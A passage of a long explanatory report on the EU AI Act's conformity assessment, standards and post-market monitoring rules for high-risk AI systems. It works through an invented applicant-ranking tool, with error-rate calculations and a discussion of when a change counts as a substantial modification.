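# Conformity assessment and continuous monitoring of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act

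## The AI Act's checks before and after a high-risk system goes on sale

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few practices and requires disclosure for chatbots and deep fakes. Most systems face no duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts their share at 85%, an estimate from the time of the original proposal. The heaviest duties fall on systems that are legal but "high-risk". Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a company must show that the system meets a set of requirements, and it must then keep checking that it does for as long as the system operates.

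### Which systems are high-risk, and who answers for them

Article 6 sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as a medical device or lift, or is itself such a product, and those laws already require an outside body to assess the product. The second applies to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An Annex III system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

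In an invented example, a software company sells a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Twelve employers use it to rank a combined 20,000 applications a month. The company has set an error limit of 5%, measured as the share of rankings that expert reviewers judge wrong. Counting one ranking per application, a tool at that limit would misrank 1,000 people a month.

The tool is clearly high-risk. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's draft guidance on classification lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as examples of high-risk systems. The company's recruiter has the final say, but a tool that materially influences a hiring decision can be high-risk even if a human makes that decision, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk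 AI*.

Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Here the software company is the provider, the 12 employers are deployers, and the applicants are neither. Under Article 25, an employer that puts its own brand on the tool or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties.

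Both the classification and the assessment of a system depend on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider says the system is for, in the conditions the provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count sales material as well as the manual when determining that purpose, so a provider cannot exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its brochure. Our ranking tool is for entry-level shop jobs, so an employer that used it to choose regional managers would be using it for a purpose nobody had tested it for.

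### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The high-risk requirements sit in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Article 8 obliges a system to meet them, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art, and the next seven articles give the substance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act as it now stands, has them in full. In brief:

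- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies, tests for and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in a process that runs through the system's whole life.
- Article 10, data: the data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must examine them for bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: the provider writes a file that demonstrates compliance, before sale, and keeps it up to date.
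- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13, information for deployers: instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known limitations.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to supervise the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an appropriate level of each and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

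The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the 5% limit in the example is the provider's own. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. Once the provider has chosen the limit as its measure of accuracy and declared it in the instructions for use, an employer or an authority can hold the provider to it.

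Many of these requirements also concern the future. A provider can largely finish its work on the training data before the first sale, but the requirements for performance "consistently throughout the lifecycle" and for oversight during use cover the years after it. An assessment just before the sale can show that the provider has good reason to expect consistent performance, but it cannot confirm that the system will perform that way.

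### A product-safety law applied to software

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a law-firm commentary, classifies the high-risk rules as product-safety obligations, which differ greatly from companies' familiar duties under data protection law. It adds that providers in financial services and HR technology may never have dealt with product-safety law before. This classification seems right and explains much about the Act that would otherwise look odd.

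EU product-safety law generally sets out what a product must achieve and leaves the manufacturer to assess whether it does, in some cases with an outside body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the product conforms and affixes the CE marking found on toys and chargers. Once the product is on sale, public authorities monitor the market and can order dangerous goods off it. The AI Act adopts each of these steps. Article 43 covers the assessment, Article 47 the declaration and Article 48 the marking. For monitoring, the Act relies on market surveillance authorities, which it defines by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product surveillance.

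The model suits a toy. The manufacturer tests a sample and the factory makes copies. If a copy is safe in March, an identical one will be safe in October, because neither the toy nor the children who use it will have changed in any way that affects safety. Surveillance is then needed only to catch bad batches, hazards that nobody thought of, and manufacturers who cheated.

Software of this kind fits the model poorly in two ways. First, the product changes. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and even a system that learns nothing in use will receive updates. The 2026 amending regulation describes systems already on the market as "individual units" of the same "type and model", terms suited to manufactured goods. A ranking tool that runs on the provider's servers may in effect have only one unit, and a single update can change it for all 12 employers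 overnight.

Second, the world changes around the product, which can make an AI tool less accurate in a way that has no equivalent for a toy. Even if the provider never changes the tool, applicants may start writing their applications with chatbots, or employers may install self-checkouts that change the job. The signals the tool relied on then mean something different and its rankings get worse, which engineers call drift.

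The Act addresses changes to the system itself. The European Commission advises providers to anticipate a system's evolution in their risk management, and notes that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment. Drift is harder to fit into these rules. The definition of a substantial modification begins with "a change to an AI system", so it is hard to see what would require a new assessment when only the applicants have changed. Any detection of drift would then depend on monitoring.

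### From assessment to withdrawal

The provider of the ranking tool first sets up a quality management system, manages risks, tests the tool and writes the technical documentation. It then carries out the conformity assessment, which for a recruitment tool it does itself. It may sell the tool only after it has signed the EU declaration of conformity, affixed the CE marking and registered the tool in an EU database.

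Once the tool is sold, the provider and the employers that use it each have duties. Each employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must also monitor how the tool operates and pass relevant information to the provider. Both the employer and the provider must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months.

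Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. Under Article 72(2), the provider must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Section 2 requirements. The Act does not define this phrase. The most natural reading is that the tool must meet the requirements at all times but need not be measured at every moment. If experts review a sample of rankings each month, for example, the provider must infer from that sample whether the tool complied between reviews and for applicants outside the sample, and must be able to defend that inference.

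Article 3 defines post-market monitoring by a more modest aim, which is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Finding problems is different from showing that there are none. A few complaints may be enough to reveal that the tool mishandles applications from people with a gap in their work history, but no number of months without complaints will by itself establish that 95% of the rankings are right.

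Problems found through monitoring can trigger further duties. The provider must report serious incidents under Article 73. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system no longer conforms must immediately bring it back into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to systems that deployers already have. If the system presents a risk in the Act's sense, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority. An employer with reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create such a risk must suspend its use.

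Article 16 requires a provider to put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment before sale, and Article 17 requires it to maintain post-market monitoring afterwards. The two checks can establish different things. Before selling a hiring tool, for example, the provider can inspect the training data, rerun a test as often as it likes and have experts examine every ranking in it. But it has not seen next year's applicants, or how a recruiter uses the tool with 300 applications to review in one afternoon. After sale it can observe both, but it often cannot observe whether the tool was right, because an applicant ranked last never gets the chance to do the job well.

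### When the duties begin

These requirements do not yet bind the provider of a recruitment tool. The original Act would have applied the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them on the ground that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The rules for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I start on 2 August 2028.

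The Act's timetable is puzzling because, read literally, it defers the requirements for high-risk systems but not the rules on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reporting, which have applied since August 2026. Article 113, which sets the timetable, still gives 2 August 2026 as the general date in the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's page *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Among the high-risk rules, it defers only Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which cover classification, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in Section 5 of that chapter, and Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reporting, are in another chapter. The page *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that carries the text of the Act, also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for incident reporting.

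These articles concern high-risk systems, but a system is high-risk only by virtue of Article 6, which is in Section 1 and does not yet apply. Both the assessment and the monitoring also check a system against Section 2, which does not yet apply either. The better reading is that these articles place no practical duty on providers until the deferred dates, when the other postponed provisions also begin to apply.

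This is an inference from the text that only the EU's Court of Justice could settle, but it has some support. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, states that the duty to report serious incidents will apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat Article 6 and "the corresponding obligations" as postponed together, though they are non-binding and do not mention Articles 43 and 72 in this connection. Against the inference, the law firm White & Case stresses in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the deferral is limited to Chapter III. But the obligations it treats as live are mainly the transparency rules, and it does not argue that monitoring or incident reporting has begun.

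The earlier date still has some effect, because some provisions in these articles bind someone other than a provider. The amended Article 72(3) requires the European Commission to publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The Commission can meet this duty before any system is high-risk in law, and providers of Annex III systems will then have three months with the guidance before their own obligations start.

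Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the European Parliament and Council, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. This example therefore assumes that the ranking tool first goes on sale after 2 December 2027. If the company had sold it to a single employer a month before that date and never significantly redesigned it, the tool could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, however much the applicants changed.

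## Carrying out the conformity assessment

The ranking tool's provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so no authority or outside expert has to examine the tool before an employer buys it. Article 43 specifies which other high-risk systems need an independent assessor.

### Finding the route under Article 43

The assessment route depends on where a system appears in the Act's annexes. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision, gives the current rules for Annex III systems but still shows the old rules for products. Providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which run from critical infrastructure to justice and include recruitment (point 4), must assess their systems themselves, a procedure called internal control. They cannot opt for a notified body, an officially designated independent assessor, instead. They can pay a private auditor to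 examine the system, but the auditor's opinion does not replace their own assessment.

For the biometric systems in point 1, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking) may choose between internal control and a notified body. A provider must use a notified body if it has applied only part of a standard, or if the relevant standards and specifications do not yet exist. It can pick any notified body unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions, in which case the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

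Providers of AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follow the procedure in the product's own law, with the Section 2 requirements added. The 2026 amending regulation rewrote this part of Article 43. The assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system under the AI Act, and that system is subject to periodic audits by a notified body. This adds a recurring check that the old paragraph did not mention, although the recitals describe the change as a technical correction.

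The new text also confirms that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Those manufacturers keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering every requirement in Section 2. A product that falls under both annexes follows the product law's procedure. This scheme no longer covers machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching AI requirements to machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

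The Commission's AI Office is also responsible for some third-party assessments, such as when one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and a biometric system built on it. The Commission must entrust these assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them. The rule covers only systems that already need a third-party assessment, so it would not apply to a ranking tool built on its provider's own language model.

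### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which sets out internal control, is very short. It asks the provider to check three things:

1. that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. that the system meets the Section 2 requirements, judging from the technical documentation;
3. that the design and development process, and the post-market monitoring, are consistent with that documentation.

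The quality management system is the company's written policies and procedures for its AI work. Article 17 lists 13 elements, including design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and an accountability framework for management and staff. For the ranking tool, the procedures would specify who can release a new version, what tests it must pass first, and who deals with an employer's complaint. Annex VI requires a check of both the procedures against Article 17 and the tool against Articles 9 to 15, because a company with excellent procedures can still produce a poor ranking tool.

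The amended Act lets small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" use a simplified form for the technical documentation. Article 63 also lets SMEs without partner or linked companies meet parts of Article 17 in a simplified way. Before 2026, it allowed this only for microenterprises.

Suppose the provider assesses version 1.0 of the ranking tool in January 2028. Expert reviewers examine its rankings of 2,000 past applications and judge 80 of them wrong, an error rate of 4%, which is within the provider's limit of 5%. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must identify the version, describe the test data and the metrics, contain the monitoring plan, and include test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. The provider completes the assessment by checking the documentation against Articles 9 to 15 and finding that it supports each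 requirement.

Annex VI does not set a sample size, prescribe a test, or require providers to have the technical documentation examined by people who did not write it. Careful providers will separate the two jobs anyway, but a provider can also complete the annex's three steps carelessly in an afternoon.

### What a notified body does

The procedure in Annex VII starts with the provider's quality management system. The provider sends the notified body its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the documentation for each system, and declares that it has not applied to any other notified body. The notified body then decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons.

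The provider also applies to have the notified body examine the AI system's technical documentation. The notified body can obtain full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. When all other reasonable means have failed, it can also ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate".

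A provider using internal control could do all of this to its own system, and would probably know better where to look. But nobody else can insist on a test that the provider would rather not run.

### Declaration, CE marking and registration

After either procedure, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance with Section 2. It must keep the declaration up to date and available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

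Article 48 requires the CE marking. Software sold online can carry a digital mark if people can easily find it through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. No notified body took part in assessing the ranking tool, so its login page would show the mark without a number. A recruiter who sees it can conclude that the provider has declared the tool compliant, but not that anyone else has checked.

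Under Article 49, the provider must also register itself and the tool in an EU database before sale. The entry includes the intended purpose, a copy of the declaration and the instructions for use. An applicant could therefore look up the tool's declared accuracy. The test reports behind that figure stay in the technical documentation, which is available to authorities on request but not to applicants. Some entries are not public. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a restricted section of the database, and critical-infrastructure systems go on national registers. Article 49 does not require registration for systems that are high-risk only because they are part of an Annex I product.

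### Is the assessment a one-off?

For the ranking tool, "one-off" is nearly right. For a system with a notified body's certificate it is wrong.

Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. The notified body can extend it only after a reassessment. If the body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Point 5 of Annex VII also requires periodic audits to confirm that the provider still follows its approved procedures, but the Act does not say how often they must take place. The notified body can choose to test the AI system again during an audit.

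Internal control produces no certificate, so the assessment has no expiry date. The provider must keep its documentation current and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but no outside body reviews the tool on a schedule. A market surveillance authority can inspect the tool or request the documentation, though it may never do so.

| System | Assessor | Certificate expires | Periodic outside audits |
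|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including recruitment | Provider | No certificate | No |
| Biometrics, where the provider may and does choose internal control | Provider | No certificate | No |
| Biometrics, with a notified body | Notified body | After four years at most | Yes |
| Annex I product, with a notified body | Notified body | After five years at most | Yes |
| Annex I product, where product law allows self-assessment | Manufacturer | No certificate | Probably not |

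The last row contains "probably" because the amended Article 43(3) is loosely drafted. It applies the audit rules to Annex I products in general, but also keeps the option of using no third party. Compulsory audits would largely defeat the purpose of that option.

These differences have little to do with how fast a system is likely to go wrong. The ranking tool processes new applicants every month, and applicants' habits change, but it gets no regular outside audits. An AI safety component in a lift may get them, even though it works under much the same conditions from year to year.

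### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards should turn broad requirements, such as Article 15's "appropriate" level of accuracy, into technical specifications. Providers need not use them, but those that follow a standard the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal benefit from a presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains in its answers to questions about AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, which must then show that the system does not conform.

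The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and quality management. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, dates the request to May 2023 and reports that the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, is the only standard ready so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and announced it at the end of that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Publication alone created no presumption of conformity, because the standard also had to be cited in the Official Journal of the European Union. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the citation came on 14 October 2026, when the Commission published Implementing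 Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

*EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that the standard mainly helps with Article 17, on quality management. Article 40(1) ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements of Section 2, but Article 17 is in Section 3, so on a strict reading a quality-management standard would give no presumption. The Commission evidently takes a broader view, since it asked for this standard and then cited it. A sentence added to Article 40(2) in 2026 also refers to a presumption covering both sections, so the broader view will probably prevail.

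Even on that view, EN 18286 does not establish whether the ranking tool is accurate enough. It also does not allow biometric providers to use internal control, because they need standards for the Section 2 requirements. Unless the Commission adopts common specifications first, they would have to use a notified body.

The other standards were still in development in late October 2026. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list the main drafts by number:

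| Draft | Subject |
|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity |
| prEN 18283 | Bias management |
| prEN 18284 | Dataset quality and governance |

In early 2026 none of these six had reached public enquiry, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures from October 2025 to finish the key standards by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry went well, the standards organisations would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. This saves time, but providers may get a first edition with known faults.

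The Commission still has to review each published standard before citing it. About three months passed between the adoption and citation of EN 18286. At that pace, a standard adopted by the summer of 2027 could still bring a presumption of conformity before the Annex III duties start in December, though providers would have little time to apply it.

In the meantime, the ranking tool's provider can assess itself directly against the articles and must document how it meets them. An existing certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, will not be enough to show compliance. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act's quality management system, so it asked for EN 18286. Systems that meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15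 of the AI Act.

### How many notified bodies there are

It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, but much of the groundwork was late. Each country needs a notifying authority to designate and supervise its notified bodies, and a separate function for market surveillance. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had designated both kinds of authority, according to a tracker from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

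Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, had told the Commission that limited assessment capacity could "massively hinder" the regulation of AI. The warning deserves some weight because Team-NB's members had been through a similar redesignation under the EU's newer medical-device laws, although Team-NB has an interest in the terms on which its members are designated.

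The 2026 amendments are meant to ease the problem. A body that already assesses products can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the product law, where the product law allows this. Existing product assessors can also check AI requirements under certain conditions, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

It is unclear how long the temporary power lasts. A recital describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, while Article 43 sets only the deadline for applying. The Annex I duties begin on 2 August 2028, six months after that deadline. If the recital is right, a body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 could not assess anything under the Act just as demand for assessments began. Article 43 can be read more practically as allowing a body that applied on time to continue, and the Commission should confirm that reading.

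None of this delays the ranking tool, which needs no notified body. That is also one of the arguments for self-assessment.

### What the finished file proves

The provider of the ranking tool now has a signed declaration and a file containing a 4% error rate. Osborne Clarke's consolidated text defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's "expected performance" before sale. "Expected" is the right word because the test measured version 1.0's error rate on 2,000 past applications, as judged by certain reviewers in January 2028, so any claim about next year's applicants is a prediction.

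The prediction depends heavily on which applications the provider chose. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 came from people with a gap in their work history. The tool misranked 15 of them, and 65 of the other 1,900. The error rate is then 15% for people with a gap and 3.4% for everyone else. If people with a gap later make up 20% of applicants instead of 5%, the overall error rate becomes:

0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 3.4% ≈ 5.7%

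That is over the provider's limit, even though the tool has not changed, it performs the same for each group as it did in the test, and every figure in the file is still correct. At 20,000 applications a month, the tool misranks about 1,150 people instead of 800.

The result also applies only to the configuration that the provider tested. If employers can choose how much weight the tool gives to weekend availability, a test at the default setting provides little evidence of how the tool performs for an employer that sets the weight to its maximum. The provider can test several settings or restrict the range that employers can choose. It can test every combination of settings only if there are few of them.

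The difficulty grows with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. A recruitment agent might screen applications, arrange interviews and send rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues argue that the basic task for the provider of such an agent is to compile a complete inventory of its external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This seems right at least for the assessment, because a provider cannot show that a file describes its system if it cannot tell how the system's behaviour has changed since the tests.

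The file lets an authority check what the provider knew on the day it signed, rerun the test and ask why the provider left out certain applicants. Without the file, a provider could change its error limit after the first complaints arrived.

### The argument over self-assessment

The main objection to internal control is that the company that wants to sell the ranking tool also decides whether it is fit to sell. The company chooses the error limit, the test data and the reviewers, and it interprets the result. The Act's vague requirements make this worse. For example, because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, a dishonest provider can pick a lenient measure and report the result truthfully, whereas it would have to lie about its results if the Act set a number.

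Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2022) raised both problems in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, an analysis of the Commission's original proposal. They read the proposal as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing, enforced mainly through conformity assessment and post-market monitoring. They recommended seven amendments or clarifications, above all that the EU turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. The delayed standards are meant to provide such criteria, but Annex VI still contains few safeguards.

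Combining the assessment with monitoring helps reveal when the assessment was wrong or is out of date. If the provider predicts a 4% error rate in January and measures 7% in June, the prediction was wrong or conditions have changed, and either way the provider has to act. Monitoring does less to make the assessment independent, because the same company makes the prediction and collects the data that would refute it. A provider that chose a favorable test set for the assessment can also choose favorable monthly samples for monitoring.

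There is still a reasonable case for self-assessment. In Recital 125, the legislature reasoned that professional certifiers had experience with product safety, while most Annex III systems pose different kinds of risk. An engineer who certifies lifts, for example, has no special insight into whether an applicant for a shop job should have been ranked higher. The provider has the data, the model and the people who understand both. Requiring a certificate for every recruitment, credit and education system would also make the shortage that Team-NB described much worse, and small providers might wait months for an assessor.

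Outside assessment has its own conflict of interest, since a provider normally chooses and pays its notified body. Audits can also miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was auditing its quality system. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or test the devices, although they had to act on evidence of a problem. Similarly, Annex VII of the AI Act allows a notified body to retest an AI system during an audit but does not require it.

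These are good reasons not to send every Annex III system to a notified body in 2027, but weaker reasons for having no outside check at all. Recital 125 limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", and Article 43(6) allows the Commission to adopt a delegated act applying Annex VII "or parts thereof" to the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. The European Parliament and the Council can each block such an act within three months, or six if they extend the period.

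The words "or parts thereof" allow the Commission to require only part of the notified-body assessment. It could, for instance, leave the assessment before sale to the provider of the ranking tool but require a notified body to audit the provider's quality system every few years. That would cost far less than full certification and would give someone outside the company a reason to examine the file regularly. The notified bodies would need preparation. Annex XIV, the new list of codes that defines what each body can assess, has codes for regulated products, biometric systems and types of technology, but none for recruitment. The Commission can add one, also by delegated act.

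Before using the power, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Both conditions favour keeping internal control. Notified bodies have little reason to hire recruitment experts until the law requires third-party assessment. Failures of internal control are hard to detect from outside, because the test reports stay with the provider and wrongly ranked applicants seldom find out. The Commission would have to rely mainly on incident reports, complaints and inspections by market surveillance authorities. If those authorities rarely ask for files, internal control could seem to work well because few people have checked.

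## Deciding whether a change requires a new assessment

The provider of the ranking tool assessed version 1.0 in January 2028, and by spring it will probably want to release version 1.1. Under Article 43(4), it must repeat the conformity assessment if the new version is a "substantial modification". The provider decides this itself, and if it finds that the modification is not substantial, it doesn't inform any authority. A provider with a notified body's certificate, however, must tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body then decides whether to assess the system again or only supplement the certificate.

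### The test in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification in one long sentence. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Has the AI system changed since it went on the market or into service? If not, there is no substantial modification.
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements? If so, it is substantial.
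4. Does the change alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system? If so, it is substantial. If the answers to steps 3 and 4 are both no, the provider can release the change without a new assessment.

For step 2, the plan must have been part of the assessment, so an entry on the provider's product roadmap is not enough. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) states explicitly that changes to the system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Point 2(f) of Annex IV requires this description to be detailed and to include the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

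*Recital 128*, which explains this rule, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That fits a ranking tool that adjusts itself every night to recruiters' choices, but it fits less well if engineers retrain the tool every quarter and release the result as a new version. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, nonetheless place controlled periodic retraining under this exception. The distinction probably matters little, since Article 3(23) already excludes any change that the provider planned in the assessment, whether or not the system learns.

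It is harder to decide whether an AI agent needs a new assessment. A recruitment agent that stores recruiters' feedback may act differently in June than in January, though nobody has released a new version. Nannini and colleagues list the boundary between adaptation that the provider anticipated and substantial modification as unsettled. The need for a new assessment should depend on whether the provider described this kind of adaptation, and its limits, before the sale.

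Step 3 depends on the meaning of "affected", which the Act does not define. Recital 128 sets a low threshold, calling for a new assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system. Article 3(23) requires that compliance "is affected", and a recital cannot override an article. But the article cannot cover only changes that make a system non-compliant, because a new assessment would be pointless if the system were certain to fail it. The duty makes most sense for changes after which the system may well comply, but the old evidence no longer shows that it does. On this reading, a new ranking model would count as affecting compliance, unlike a new colour scheme.

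The concept comes from general product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, sets out three criteria, which Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, compares with the Act's definition. A modified product counts as new if:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
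- someone makes the product available or puts it into service.

The AI Act is stricter on the last point, since Article 43(4) requires a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system. The Blue Guide's focus on added risk suggests that a change that only improves a system should not normally make it a new product. For example, it would be hard to call the ranking tool a new product after an update that cut its error rate from 4% to 3% and made nothing else worse.

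A new assessment is also less work than it sounds. According to the Blue Guide, manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. For example, the ranking tool's provider could keep its evidence on logging if it had changed only the ranking model. The provider also does not have to wait for a notified body, so the extra work is mostly testing that a careful company would do before a release anyway. Concern about delaying improvements is therefore a fairly weak reason to read "substantial" narrowly for recruitment tools, though it is a better reason for biometric systems, whose providers may have to wait for a notified body.

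### Who answers for the change

Under Article 25(1)(b), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. An employer that retrained the ranking tool on its own staff records might therefore have to write technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity, tasks that few HR departments could do.

Article 25(1)(c) applies the same rule to anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to build a tool that filters job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because of the new purpose, even if it never alters the chatbot.

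The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but under Article 25(2) it must normally give the new provider the information and technical access needed for compliance. Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to oblige the modifier to notify the original provider, so the software company could still believe that 12 employers use its tool when one of them has legally become the provider of a different system.

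### Five changes to a recruitment tool

In a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr applies the definition to a system much like the ranking tool. A retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level retail jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. That seems right, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed and nobody has assessed the new ones.

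Schnurr then describes four variants in which less changes, and mostly leaves the answers open.

In one example, a retailer leaves its hiring software unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises, although all 2,000 applications in the test were for shop jobs. Schnurr thinks that a move from one Annex III use to another is presumably substantial, but finds the answer unclear when a purpose expands within a single use. Since the intended purpose includes the conditions of use, a new assessment seems necessary if the provider rewrites its instructions to cover, say, regional managers. An employer that extends the use on its own initiative has failed to follow the instructions for use. But it has not obviously changed the intended purpose, because the provider specifies that, so it is unclear whether the employer has also become a provider.

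Another variant has the HR department retrain the model periodically on the latest 12 months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift between demographic groups. Suppose the ranking tool's provider does this and tests version 1.1 on 2,000 applications, again with 100 from people with a gap in their work history:

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
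| Wrong rankings, all applicants | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) | 76 of 2,000 (3.8%) |
| Wrong rankings, people with a gap | 15 of 100 (15%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Wrong rankings, everyone else | 65 of 1,900 (3.4%) | 56 of 1,900 (2.9%) |

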